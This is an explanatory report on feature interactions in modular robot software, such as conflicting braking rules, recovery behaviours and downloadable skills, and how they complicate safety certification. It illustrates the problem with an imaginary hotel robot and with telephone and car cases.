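# Feature interaction in modular robot software and what it means for safety certification

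## How robot software is divided into modules, and what a certificate covers

A modular robot runs software made of separately developed units, called modules, each with its own inputs and outputs. One team may write the module that recognises people in camera images, another the module that chooses a route, and a third the module that stops the wheels when somebody steps in front of the robot. Modules that each work correctly alone can behave dangerously together. Software engineers call this feature interaction. One feature changes how another behaves, and the combination does something that neither does alone. A feature is a unit of behaviour that users or engineers recognise and can add to a system.

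Modular software complicates certification, the formal judgement by the maker or an outside body that a product meets stated safety requirements. That judgement is based on examining a robot with a particular set of modules, but owners can now add modules to a robot they already own, in one recent case in about a minute.

### The usual division

Perception modules turn sensor readings into an estimate of the robot's surroundings. Planning modules use that estimate to choose what to do next, such as which corridor to take, and control modules turn the choice into commands for the motors. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the software packages that robot builders download and combine into much the same groups.

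Safety functions differ from a robot's other functions because they exist to reduce a risk, and their failure would raise that risk. The standard example is a protective stop, which halts the machine when a person comes too close. Builders often run it on a simple controller, separate from the computer that does the planning.

A skill is a module that lets the robot perform a task, such as opening a door, and that an owner can install or replace after delivery. Skills fit badly into a scheme that divides software into perception, planning and control. Opening a door requires finding the handle, planning a path for the arm and controlling how hard it pulls, so a door-opening skill may bring its own software for all three to a robot that already has it.

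Layered robot software is an old idea. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, which stacked simple reactive behaviours, and a 1997 three-layer design that separated deliberation, the sequencing of steps and fast reactions.

### The example robot

In the rest of this report, "the example robot" is an imaginary hotel robot with wheels and an arm. It drives at 1.0 m/s and brings hot drinks to guests. Four of its modules are relevant here.

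| Module | Kind | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Planning | Reverses the robot after 10 seconds without progress |
| Protective stop | Safety function | Must bring the robot to rest within 0.5 m of travel after detecting a person |
| Tray carrying | Skill | Brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s², to avoid spilling hot liquid |
| Door opening | Skill | Opens doors with the arm; the hotel downloads it after delivery |

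Each rule makes sense for the module that contains it. Reversing, for instance, gets the robot out of dead ends.

### How modules exchange messages

Many builders connect their modules with the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that Chen and colleagues describe as the de facto standard. Despite its name, ROS runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Its basic unit is the node, an independent process responsible for one task. Nodes communicate through three kinds of interface.

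A topic is a named stream of messages. Any node can publish to it, and every node that subscribes to it receives the messages. In the example robot, a laser-scanner node would publish distance readings many times a second, and both the route planner and the protective stop could subscribe. Because several nodes can publish to the same topic, a wheel controller that subscribes to a topic for speed commands can receive commands from more than one module.

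Services work by request and response. The tray-carrying skill might query the arm's node to check whether the gripper is closed, then wait for the response. Many nodes can send requests to a service, but only one node can respond to them.

Actions suit long tasks, such as driving to a guest's room. The requesting node sends a goal, which the driving node accepts or rejects. If it accepts, it reports progress on a feedback topic and sends a result at the end. It also records each goal's current state (executing, cancelling, succeeded). The requester can cancel the goal partway or send a new one that replaces it.

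When a message arrives, it triggers a callback, a piece of code in the receiving node. A scheduler called the executor decides when each callback runs, so how quickly a node reacts depends partly on what else the executor has to run. ROS also fixes the format of each message in advance. A speed command must contain numbers in the right fields, but the format has no field for how gently the sender needs the robot to brake. Connections between nodes can also fail unnoticed. Chen and colleagues mention that a misspelled topic name can leave a node without data.

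Modular software makes it easy to assemble a robot from other people's work. The builder of the example robot could use Navigation2 for route planning, MoveIt2 for arm movement and ros2_control for motor control, three of the ten projects that Chen and colleagues studied. Different teams tend to develop and maintain these subsystems independently, which Chen and colleagues say makes it even harder to get the whole robot right.

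### From hazards to a safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a moving arm within reach of a person or, on the example robot, a cup of hot coffee at the height of a child's face. In a risk assessment, the maker lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides which risks need reducing. The 2024 draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bases how dependable a safety function must be on estimates of the severity of the harm, the probability that it occurs, and the possibility of avoiding it. For most hazards, the draft puts inherently safe design first, safeguards such as a protective stop second, and instructions to the user last.

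Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, on a scale from a to e. Level d, common for robots, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation and one in ten million. The 2011 standards for industrial robots required level d for almost all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 editions mostly replace that requirement with a list of safety functions, each with its own default level, such as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. The performance level measures only how reliably a function works as designed, so the risk assessment must determine whether the design itself is right, for example whether half a metre is the right stopping distance.

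A safety case gathers all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the example robot, the top claim might be that it can carry hot drinks along hotel corridors with acceptable risk to guests. Narrower claims would support it, including that the robot stops within 0.5 m of detecting a person. The evidence for that claim would be the braking tests and the failure calculations for the sensor. The argument is specific to the given use, so one made for corridors may not hold on a ramp.

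### Who assesses a robot, and against which standards

In the European Union, the maker of most machinery carries out the risk assessment and signs a declaration that the machine conforms to the law. Outside firms also test and certify robots, because the law requires it for some machines or because buyers ask for it. Standards make the maker's task easier because authorities presume that a machine built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) restates this rule.

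ISO 12100 sets out how to assess the risks of any machine, but the UK government (2026) notes in its list of machinery standards that following ISO 12100 does not give a full presumption of conformity. Robots also have more specific standards, which differ mainly by who can approach the machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early draft of rules common to all robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. Service robots have no such limit, and people of any age or ability may use them.

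ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm without a gripper or a job has no definite hazards yet. Part 2 covers the finished application, which is usually built by a separate company called an integrator. ISO published the current edition in February 2025, and the Commission added both parts to its list on 7 September 2026. The Commission's decision repeals that list on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation replaces the directive behind it.

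The example robot falls outside ISO 10218 twice over. Part 2 leaves out the mobility of arms on moving platforms, and also places open to the public, as the scope statement in CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European edition, makes clear. (A factory robot with wheels and an arm has a home in the United States, in the R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that its newest part deals with the duties of users.)

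A hotel robot comes under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, whose published edition dates from 2014. In mid-2026 the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval, and it is not among the Commission's September additions. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already offers a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so makers appear to be preparing for it. Several headings in the 2024 draft closely match the example robot's hazards: instability while carrying loads, braking, localization and navigation, and autonomous decisions and actions. Most hazards in the draft have their own verification subsection, and a general chapter on verification and validation follows.

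In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind technical advances.

### The configuration behind the certificate

A certificate or declaration applies to a configuration. Under the present EU directive, the maker's declaration identifies a machine by details such as its function, model, type and serial number. The evidence behind the declaration is narrower, because the tests covered particular hardware running a particular version of the software, in the conditions and for the use the maker intended. For the example robot, the tests covered the wheels, arm, route planner, protective stop and tray-carrying skill, at 1.0 m/s in hotel corridors.

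This arrangement works for a machine whose software rarely changes, but robot software is changing increasingly often. Makers send over-the-air updates, which deliver new software through a network connection. They also retrain the learned models inside a module on new data, which can change how the module behaves while its name, inputs and outputs stay the same. The newest source of changes is the skill store, where the owner chooses what to add.

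### Skill stores

LimX Dynamics, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, launched its LimX Skill Store in Shenzhen on 30 November 2026. The founder, Zhang Wei, told a robot to pass him the water on the table, and it could not. After he installed a grasping skill from the store, it picked up the water and handed it to him, according to 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026). 金融界's *让飞轮转起来！逐际动力LIMX DAY 2026发布技能商城、技能工坊与X-World生态基金* (2026) reports that installation took about a minute. 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026) identifies the robot as Oli, the company's full-size humanoid, and reports that nobody controlled it remotely.

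The software underneath has three layers, which resemble designs from the 1990s. System 2 uses language models, vision-language models and world models (which predict how the surroundings will change) for reasoning, and manages the robot's memory and skills. System 1 turns that reasoning into movement. System 0 handles balance and fast feedback. On this description, a new skill relies on the same balance layer as all the robot's existing skills.

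LimX expects many people to supply skills. Users can upload skills as well as download them, and a companion product, LimX Skill Studio, lets people without programming experience make new ones. Before the launch, a volunteer filmed a dance of about ten seconds. The tool took five to seven minutes to extract the movements and train on them, and then another humanoid, Luna, performed the dance. Zhang said such training used to take two weeks. The tools support several robot bodies, including two-legged and two-armed versions of a modular robot called TRON2. LimX uses data from robots at work to improve the underlying model, from which it develops further skills.

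快科技 reports that a skill goes on sale once it has passed verification, and that the store can then distribute it to many robots. The three launch reports do not describe the tests or mention whether LimX tests a skill together with others that a customer may have installed, which is what a certifier would most want to know.

The demonstration shows that installing a skill on a delivered robot works, but it is weak evidence of how robots in daily use will handle many skills at once. Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) reports that, at the same event, Zhang predicted that no humanoid now on display would be used in future large-scale applications, and complained that today's robots still need people to look after them.

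Industrial robots have had something similar for longer. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work beside people, has run UR+, a catalogue of other firms' grippers and software plug-ins, since 2016. AEROS, a research system built by Qin and colleagues, goes further in defining what an installable module should contain. Each package holds a description of what it lets the robot do, the executable code with its input and output types, any learned models, a list of the permissions it needs, and details of version and compatibility. The robot's software can check and register a package without examining its inner logic. Once installed, a package can be configured, activated, deactivated and removed. In simulated trials, a robot arm completed every task attempted after a module was swapped into the running system. The package format covers compatibility and access but has no separate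 entry for a module's assumptions about how the rest of the robot moves.

The example robot's door-opening skill comes from a store of this kind. The hotel installs it without removing any of the robot's other three modules. The robot's certificate is based on tests of those three modules.

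## What counts as a feature interaction

Telephone companies added separately written software to working systems decades before robot makers did. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, dates the first telephone features to the 1960s, when computers took over control of switches. Different developers wrote the features at different times, and subscribers chose the ones they needed. By the late 1980s, the features' effects on one another had become a crisis for the industry, according to *Feature Interactions* (2014), the report of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Researchers held the first workshop on the problem in 1992.

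### Two features on a busy line

The standard example pairs call waiting with call forwarding on busy. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) explains call waiting with a subscriber, Nancy, who is talking to Greg when John calls her. Suppose Nancy also has call forwarding on busy.

1. John's call arrives, and the network finds Nancy's line busy.
2. With call waiting alone, John would hear ringing and Nancy would hear a special tone. By briefly pressing the hook of her telephone, she could put Greg on hold and talk to John.
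3. With call forwarding alone, the network would send John's call to another number that Nancy had chosen, perhaps her secretary's.
4. Nancy has both features, and the busy line triggers both. John's call cannot wait on her line and also leave it.

Suppose Nancy has call waiting and a forwarding feature that sends calls to her secretary when her line is busy, and John calls while she is on the phone. Neither feature has a bug, but what happens to John's call depends on how the network combines them. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, modelled a telephone line as a stack of features on top of the basic service. Events enter at the top, and each feature can pass an event down, replace it or consume it. Call waiting consumes the event that marks the line as busy. If call waiting is above forwarding, the busy event never reaches forwarding,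 and John waits. If forwarding is above call waiting, his call goes to the secretary and Nancy never hears the call-waiting tone. In both cases the subscriber does not get what she expected from one of her features, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) point out in *Feature interaction*.

Calder and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which the two features belong to different people. Ann's telephone blocks outgoing calls to Carl. She calls Bob, who is busy and forwards his calls to Carl, so Ann reaches the number her telephone should have blocked.

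Interactions like these were common. Griffeth, who worked at the telephone research company Bellcore, examined eight widely used features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, 37 in all. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) describes how engineers worked out the right behaviour one feature at a time, and the practice continued. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012) lists the features that disable call waiting or change how it works on one office telephone system.

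### Cars, homes and robots

As software took over braking and engine control, cars developed the same problem. *Feature Interactions* (Atlee, 2011) collects cases from the US road safety regulator. On a slippery road, cruise control and traction control could together raise engine power while the wheels were slipping, which the driver felt as sudden acceleration. The remedy was to advise drivers not to use cruise control on such roads. In the 2010 Toyota Prius, the hybrid braking system (which recovers energy as the car slows) interacted with the anti-lock brakes. On rough or slick surfaces, the braking force dropped after the anti-lock system acted, and the car took longer to stop. Atlee cites 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

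In a home, two devices can interact without exchanging messages, because both affect the same room. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) compared pairs of automation rules from smart-home apps and found 99 potential conflicts through the physical surroundings. It also notes that opening a window changes the temperature in one home but may not in another. The same two rules can therefore interact in one building and not in another, so testing them in one building is not enough to rule out an interaction elsewhere.

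In 1994, Braithwaite and Atlee listed robotics among the fields with layered systems like the telephone's. A good robotic example comes from Alice, a driverless car that Caltech entered in a 2007 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a scenario loosely based on Alice's tests. Alice approaches a junction where other cars are waiting, detects them and brakes to give way. Braking tips its laser scanners towards the ground, so it can no longer detect the cars. When Alice stops, the scanners level out and detect the cars again, but the software treats them as new arrivals. Alice then drives into the junction. Braking has changed what the perception software can detect, although the braking and perception software have exchanged no message about it.

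### Changed behaviour or a broken requirement

Researchers use two main definitions. The broader one counts any influence of one feature on another. Zave defines a feature interaction as "some way in which a feature or features modify or influence another feature" in determining what the whole system does. In *Feature Modularity*, Atlee (2014) defines it as a feature behaving differently in the presence of another feature than it does in isolation. "In isolation" has to mean with only the basic system present, since call waiting does nothing without a telephone service.

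The narrower definition counts only broken requirements. Let F1 and F2 be features and R1 and R2 the requirements that they should meet. The features interact if all three of these statements hold:

- F1 ⊨ R1 (F1 alone meets R1)
- F2 ⊨ R2 (F2 alone meets R2)
- F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ R1 ∧ R2 (F1 and F2 together fail R1, R2 or both)

The example robot contains an interaction of this kind. Its protective stop must bring it to rest within 0.5 m (R1), and its tray-carrying skill must brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² (R2). From 1.0 m/s, the protective stop alone can meet R1 by braking at 1.0 m/s² or harder. At 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance v²/(2a) is 1.0²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.0 m, twice the limit in R1. With both features active, the robot cannot meet both requirements from that speed.

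Classen, Heymans and Schobbens (2008), in *What's in a Feature*, make this definition more exact. They treat a feature as a requirement R, a specification S of what the software does, and a set of assumptions W about its surroundings. For a burglar alarm, W includes the assumption that burglars move about when they break in. The feature is consistent if S and W together guarantee R. This definition is useful for robots because one module can make another's assumptions false without changing its code, as braking did to Alice's perception.

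Classen and colleagues also require the interacting set to be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature ends the violation. Otherwise engineers could add any third feature from the same system to a conflicting pair and count the result as a new interaction.

The order of an interaction is the smallest number of features that must be present together for it to occur. The braking conflict has order two. An interaction of order three occurs when, for example, three modules each need 40% of a robot's processor. Any two can run together, but all three need 120%, so something will run late. Counting conventions differ. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, subtract one, so a conflict between two features has order one. Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *WIFI*, call the full number of features the cardinality.

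The broad definition also includes all the cases in which features cooperate as their designers planned. Engineers can check for interactions under the narrow definition, but only against written requirements.

### Why the notion was hard to pin down

Bruns surveyed the competing notions in *Foundations for Features* (2005) and reported that a simple and precise account "has proven difficult". Böhm and colleagues were still addressing the question in March 2026, in a talk titled "What is a Feature Interaction?"

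What counts as a feature interaction depends partly on how "feature" is defined. Classen and colleagues tabulated eight published definitions. One covers only what users can see, and another covers anything that users or other programs might want to control, which could include a communication protocol.

Whether two features count as interacting also depends on how the system combines them. Zave gives the example of two features for handling a busy line, B1 and B2, where B2 has higher priority. If a general rule in the system always picks the feature with the highest priority, B1 sometimes does not act when its own description requires it to, which is an interaction. Without such a rule, a developer who adds B2 has to edit B1's description to exclude those situations. Callers would notice no difference between the two systems, but the second has no interaction because B1 always does what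 its description specifies.

New features also change what the words in old requirements mean. In *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, Bredereke describes a subscriber, B, who forwards all calls to C, while C blocks calls from A. If A calls B, whether the call should reach C depends on whether the caller is now A or B, which the designer of the blocking feature may never have had to decide. Atlee mentions that even "busy" took on a more refined meaning as features accumulated.

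As the idea of feature interaction spread, each field adapted it to its own systems. The Dagstuhl organisers listed uses in internet applications, cars, families of related software products and computational biology, and complained that nobody had properly compared these uses.

### Faults, bad connections and emergent behaviour

A fault inside one module can look like an interaction when its effects appear elsewhere. In the 2003 Toyota Sequoia, the skid control software miscalculated the steering angle at low speeds. The car then activated traction or stability control unnecessarily, and could brake without lighting its brake lights. There were no reported crashes but several near misses. Atlee lists this as an interaction in which an error spread from one feature to another. The formal definition excludes it because the skid control failed its own requirement before any other feature was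 involved. The distinction matters for testing because testing modules one at a time could have exposed the Sequoia's error but cannot expose the braking conflict on the example robot.

Mismatched interfaces also differ from feature interactions. Chen and colleagues studied 121 "interaction bugs" in robot software, which they define by failures arising at the boundary between components. In 19% of these bugs, developers had set up the connections between nodes and interfaces incorrectly. If the connection is corrected, both modules work as intended. In a feature interaction, the messages can all arrive on time and in the right format, and the problem is what the modules do with them. Some of the 121 bugs may also be feature interactions, but the total is not a count of feature interactions.

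Emergent behaviour is the hardest concept to separate from feature interaction, because some researchers define one in terms of the other. The Dagstuhl report treats feature interactions as a form of emergent behaviour, the kind that nobody can deduce from the individual parts, and mentions swarms and market crashes as other forms. A workable test is minimality, which means checking whether a particular small set of parts is responsible for the behaviour. If 30 delivery robots jam a corridor, removing any one of them probably won't clear the jam, so no such set exists. In a feature interaction, an engineer can name the features involved, and removing one of them ends the interaction.

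An intended override, by contrast, is a feature interaction under the broad definition. A child lock, for example, stops the power windows from working as they would without it. The only difference from the telephone conflict is that engineers planned the override, documented it and can test for it.

### Three hard cases

Brake override shows how much the narrow definition depends on wording. If a driver presses both pedals, the accelerator and the brake issue conflicting commands. Brake override is a third feature that resolves the conflict by deliberately overruling the accelerator. If the accelerator's requirement is "pressing the pedal speeds up the car", the override violates it, so the features interact under the narrow definition. Adding "unless the driver is braking" to the requirement removes the violation without changing how the car behaves.

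Apel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, features that satisfy the specification do not interact. According to Atlee, Zave saw a drawback in this: to verify a system, engineers would need requirements that specify how all its features interact. Developers had split the system into features to avoid writing such requirements.

Cars also provide the second case. An anti-theft system keeps the doors locked, and a crash system unlocks them after an impact so that rescuers can get in. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction*, imagine a thief who hits the front bumper of a locked car with a hammer. The crash system registers an impact and unlocks the doors. Both definitions count this as an interaction, but neither settles whether it is a bad one. After a real crash, unlocking is what everyone wants, and a car that stayed locked could cost lives. After the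 hammer blow, the same two features produce the same result and help the thief. (Atlee reports that in practice a thief who kicks a parked car gets nothing, because engineers resolve this conflict during development.)

The narrow definition does not cover the third case, which Nhlabatsi and colleagues take from Hall's work on email. One feature forwards any message sent to a group address to all the group's members. Another replies automatically to the group address when a member is on holiday. The group feature forwards that reply to everyone, including the absent member, whose account replies again, and the cycle repeats without end. Both features meet their requirements, so in the notation above, F1 ⊕ F2 meets R1 ∧ R2. The pair violates a third requirement, that one message should not set off an endless stream of others, which nobody had written down because neither feature could break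 it alone. The broad definition covers the loop because each feature keeps triggering the other.

### Wanted, harmless and dangerous interactions

The broad definition covers both good and bad changes in behaviour, so deciding whether an interaction is harmful takes a separate judgement. Zave stresses that some interactions are helpful, and criticises most of the literature for assuming otherwise. Advanced cruise control, for example, works by overriding basic cruise control when there is slower traffic ahead. Other interactions are unplanned but harmless. If call screening rejects a call, the telephone never displays the caller's number, but the subscriber loses nothing.

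Many unwanted interactions in robots are not dangerous in themselves. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 paper, warns that if each safety module applies its own strictest criterion, the combined restrictions make the robot reject workable plans or stop unnecessarily. If the example robot stops unnecessarily in an empty corridor, the coffee arrives late, but the same stop in front of a fire exit could be more serious.

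The features' own requirements cannot settle such questions, because they do not cover the corridor, the fire exit or the thief. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that is carrying a donor organ when turbulence drains its battery. One feature directs it to land at once, and another keeps it flying to the hospital. Landing protects the drone but may mean the patient does not get the organ, while flying on risks losing both the drone and the organ. Somebody has to decide what the whole system is for and how much risk is acceptable, and write that down as a requirement on the drone rather than on either feature.

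Zave found that well-established principles for a whole telephone system were "few and far between". Robot makers are better placed than telephone engineers because they must consider harm from the complete machine in the risk assessment, whichever module causes it. Atlee similarly advises aiming for safety rather than absolute correctness when a system has too many features to get everything right. A requirement such as "the robot never drives while its arm is gripping something fixed to the building" applies to every combination of modules, including ones the maker never tried. But the maker has to think of the requirement first, and a risk assessment done before the door-opening skill was added may well not include it.

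## How planning, safety and task modules interfere with one another

The example robot's protective stop and tray-carrying skill conflict because both control the same wheels. Other modules interfere without sharing a motor. They may affect the same physical quantity, rely on the same data, compete for the same processor, or react to what another module has just done.

### Conflicting commands to one motor

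At 1.0 m/s, the protective stop requires the robot to brake at 1.0 m/s², twice the tray-carrying skill's limit. If the robot brakes at the skill's limit, it is still moving at about 0.7 m/s after half a metre and hits anyone standing there. If it brakes at 1.0 m/s², it stops in time but may spill hot coffee, possibly on that person.

Some wheel controllers would produce a worse result than following either module alone. Suppose the controller follows whichever message arrived last, and both modules send braking commands equally often. It then alternates between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s², which averages 0.75 m/s². The robot takes about 0.67 m to stop, which is too far for the protective stop, and half the time it brakes too hard for the tray.

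*Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana et al., 2026) warns of a similar effect when software blends skills, merging the commands of several into one. Skills that control different parts of the body interfere little, but two that drive the same joints may produce a combined command that neither would have issued alone.

Tests can easily miss the braking conflict because it depends on speed. Below about 0.7 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s² stops the robot within half a metre and both modules meet their requirements, so a test at 0.6 m/s would not reveal the conflict.

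Giving safety functions priority would not resolve every such conflict, because both commands may come from safety functions. *Safe Composition through Dynamic Feature Interaction Resolution* (Kang, 2021) gives the example of two safety features in a car that send conflicting acceleration commands to the engine controller. Together, the two features may violate a safety requirement that would hold with either feature alone.

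Chen and colleagues describe a real bug of this kind in MoveIt2, software for moving robot arms. Several controllers were assigned the same joint and competed for it, and control failed.

### Separate motors, one physical quantity

Adaptive cruise control uses a car's engine and brakes to hold a set speed, and lane centring uses the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The two features control different parts of the car, but Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software using Lightweight Analysis* that without coordination they could still roll it over.

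Cruise control and lane centring interact through the car's sideways acceleration, v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the radius of the bend. Cruise control sets v and lane centring sets r. Suppose cruise control is bringing the car back up to its set speed while lane centring steers it round a bend. If the speed rises by half, the sideways acceleration more than doubles (1.5² = 2.25). An engineer who searched the software for motors with two sources of commands would miss this interaction.

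The example robot's arm can affect whether it is safe to drive, even though the arm and the wheels have separate motors and separate software. When the arm reaches for a door handle, it shifts the robot's weight to one side, so a turn that was safe with the arm folded may now tip the robot over.

### Shared data and assumptions

A route planner needs the robot's width, and it probably uses the width the maker measured with the arm folded. If the tray-carrying skill holds the tray out to one side, the planner may choose a gap that is too narrow, and the tray hits a door frame or a guest's elbow. This can happen even when every message between the two modules is correct, because the tray makes the planner's assumption about width false. Braking did the same to an assumption in the perception software on Alice, the driverless car.

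The tray may also block part of the laser scanner's view, so that the robot detects a person later. The protective stop would still meet its requirement to stop the robot within 0.5 m of travel after detection, but the robot would stop closer to the person or hit them. A requirement that applies only after detection doesn't protect against another module that delays detection.

In another MoveIt2 bug, the planning software lacked the collision geometry it needed, so it let the robot run into obstacles. This was an ordinary programming fault, but a newly installed skill that changed the robot's outline could cause the same problem even if the code had no faults.

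### Timing and computing resources

Braking at 1.0 m/s² is enough for the protective stop only if it starts at the moment of detection. At 1.0 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay uses 0.1 m of the available distance. For a delay t, the required deceleration is v²/(2(d − vt)), where v is the speed and d is the 0.5 m limit.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
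| None | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 0.40 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 0.25 s | 0.25 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | None | Impossible |

A module that has nothing to do with braking could delay a protective stop. Suppose the door-opening skill uses most of the processor to find the handle in camera images. If the software that detects people runs on the same computer, it may finish late. Running the protective stop on a separate controller helps only if that controller has its own means of detecting people.

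Chen and colleagues found several timing and resource bugs. In one, Navigation2 repeatedly added a node to the executor and removed it, which used a lot of processor time. In MAVROS, which connects ROS to drone autopilots, one callback waited for another to finish, but the settings did not allow the two to run at the same time, so neither could proceed. Muscedere and colleagues list eight ways that feature interactions show up in code, including this kind of deadlock, competition for scarce resources and endless loops of messages.

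Other timing bugs appear only when messages arrive in a certain order. When one Navigation2 node received a new map, it deleted the old one from memory. If a laser scan arrived at the same moment, another part of the node tried to read the deleted map, and the node crashed. Software with a bug like this can pass the same test many times before it fails.

### Recovery behaviour and the door failure

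Many modules have a recovery behaviour for when the robot gets stuck. The route planner, for example, reverses the robot after 10 seconds without progress. Because the planner measures only progress, it may do this even when another module has stopped the robot on purpose.

Suppose the hotel's doors have springs that close them. The robot's protective stop blocks movement towards a person but allows movement away, and its door-opening skill protects the arm by letting go of a door if the robot moves away from it. All three choices are reasonable, but they can combine as follows.

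1. The robot opens a door and holds it open with its arm while driving through.
2. A guest steps into the doorway from the other side. The protective stop halts the robot, which is still holding the door.
3. The guest tries to squeeze past. After 10 seconds without progress, the planner reverses the robot.
4. The movement pulls the arm away from the door, and the door-opening skill lets go.
5. The door swings shut onto the guest.

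This happens only when all three modules are present. The table shows what the same guest would experience if the robot kept its basic driving ability but lacked one of the modules.

| Modules present | What the robot does | Does the door hit the guest? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop and route planner | It can pass only if somebody else has propped the door open. It halts, then reverses | No, because the robot was not holding the door |
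| Protective stop and door opening | It halts and holds the door until the guest has passed | No |
| Route planner and door opening | It does not halt for the guest, so the 10 seconds never run out | No, but the robot may hit the guest |
| All three | It halts, reverses and lets go | Yes |

The door failure is therefore an interaction of order three. An engineer could test every pair of these modules in this doorway and never see the door close on anyone. The pair without the protective stop is dangerous in a different way, but nobody would sell a robot without that stop.

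The order depends on what else can block the robot. If a luggage trolley got wedged under the robot's wheels in the doorway, the planner would reverse the robot after 10 seconds even if the protective stop had not triggered. The door-opening skill would let go of the door, which could hit somebody standing beside the trolley. Only two modules are needed in that situation, so engineers who say the interaction has order three are also claiming that nothing in the surroundings can block the robot in this way.

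Recovery behaviour can also go wrong within a single module. In one Navigation2 bug, a programming error stopped the planner from recalculating its route once a second, as it was supposed to. When an obstacle suddenly blocked the way, the robot started its recovery behaviour and hesitated in front of it for a long time before finding a new route.

### Handovers between skills

The door failure begins when one module takes control while another is halfway through a task. Handovers between skills carry the same risk. In the options framework, the standard approach, each skill has a set of states from which it can start and a condition for finishing. To run two skills in sequence, a developer ensures that the first finishes in a state from which the second can start.

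Gigliotti and colleagues point out that interruptions remove this guarantee. If a planner can switch skills at any moment, the first skill may leave the robot in a state that the second skill's developers never prepared for. The example robot might receive an urgent order while it is gripping a door handle. If it switches straight to the tray-carrying skill, that skill starts with the arm stretched out and still holding the handle.

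Most systems deal with this by bringing the robot to rest before starting the next skill. Gigliotti and colleagues argue that stopping wastes useful momentum, for example when a humanoid has to jump while running. The hotel robot has a more basic problem. Even when stationary, it is not always in a suitable state for the next skill, because it may be holding a heavy door open.

Some researchers train short connecting movements between skills, and others retrain the skills until they fit together. Gigliotti and colleagues report that retraining has produced the best published results on long tasks, but it makes the skills less independent. They found no method that leaves the original skills unchanged, adds a connecting movement between them and allows a switch at any moment. A skill store would need all three, since its customers install finished skills from different developers and may interrupt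 them at any time.

Training each skill to start from a wide range of states seems to help. In a demonstration, Gigliotti and colleagues added a kicking skill to a humanoid's existing walking skill. The robot resumed walking after a kick without special training for the transition, because the walking skill could already recover from the positions that kicking left the robot in. They give no success rates, and walking is probably more forgiving than most skills, so this is only weak evidence for the approach.

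### Interaction bugs in ten robot projects

The study by Chen and colleagues is the best available evidence on how often robot modules fail together. Using keyword searches and manual checks, they found 364 interaction bugs among 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects. In a random sample of 121 of these bugs, 83 arose between parts of the robot's software, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment.

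Chen and colleagues classified the bugs by cause and did not identify which were feature interactions. Most of the 83 software bugs probably do not meet the narrow definition. Forty are ordinary integration faults. In 23 of these, developers had connected or named things incorrectly, and in the other 17, a module misused a message format, for example by leaving out a field or misinterpreting a timestamp.

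Several of the bugs described above are harder to classify.

| Bug | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several controllers for one joint | Feature interaction | Each controller could work if it had the joint to itself |
| Map deleted while in use | Borderline | Updating the map and reading it both work alone, but they belong to the same node |
| Deadlock between callbacks | Integration fault | The developers chose scheduling settings that could never work |
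| Excessive processor use | Fault in one module | The node wastes time by itself, though it may slow down others |
| Failure to recalculate the route | Fault in one module | The planner does not meet its own requirement |

The classification affects how engineers should look for a bug, but it does not reliably indicate how dangerous the bug is. Of the 86 bugs whose effects Chen and colleagues could identify, 27 crashed the software and seven prevented the robot from ending an action properly. In one of those seven, an unhandled error left a robot driving at its last commanded speed. They also cite a case in which pressing "cancel" crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle.

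The sample may also contain too few true feature interactions, because Chen and colleagues included only bugs that a project had labelled as bugs, closed and fixed. If a hotel reported the door failure, the developers of the protective stop, the planner and the door-opening skill could each reply that their module was working as designed. No project would then have a faulty line of code to correct, so the failure would not enter a study like this one. The numbers are good evidence that integration faults are common, but they are little help in estimating how common feature interactions are.

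### Uber in Tempe, 2018

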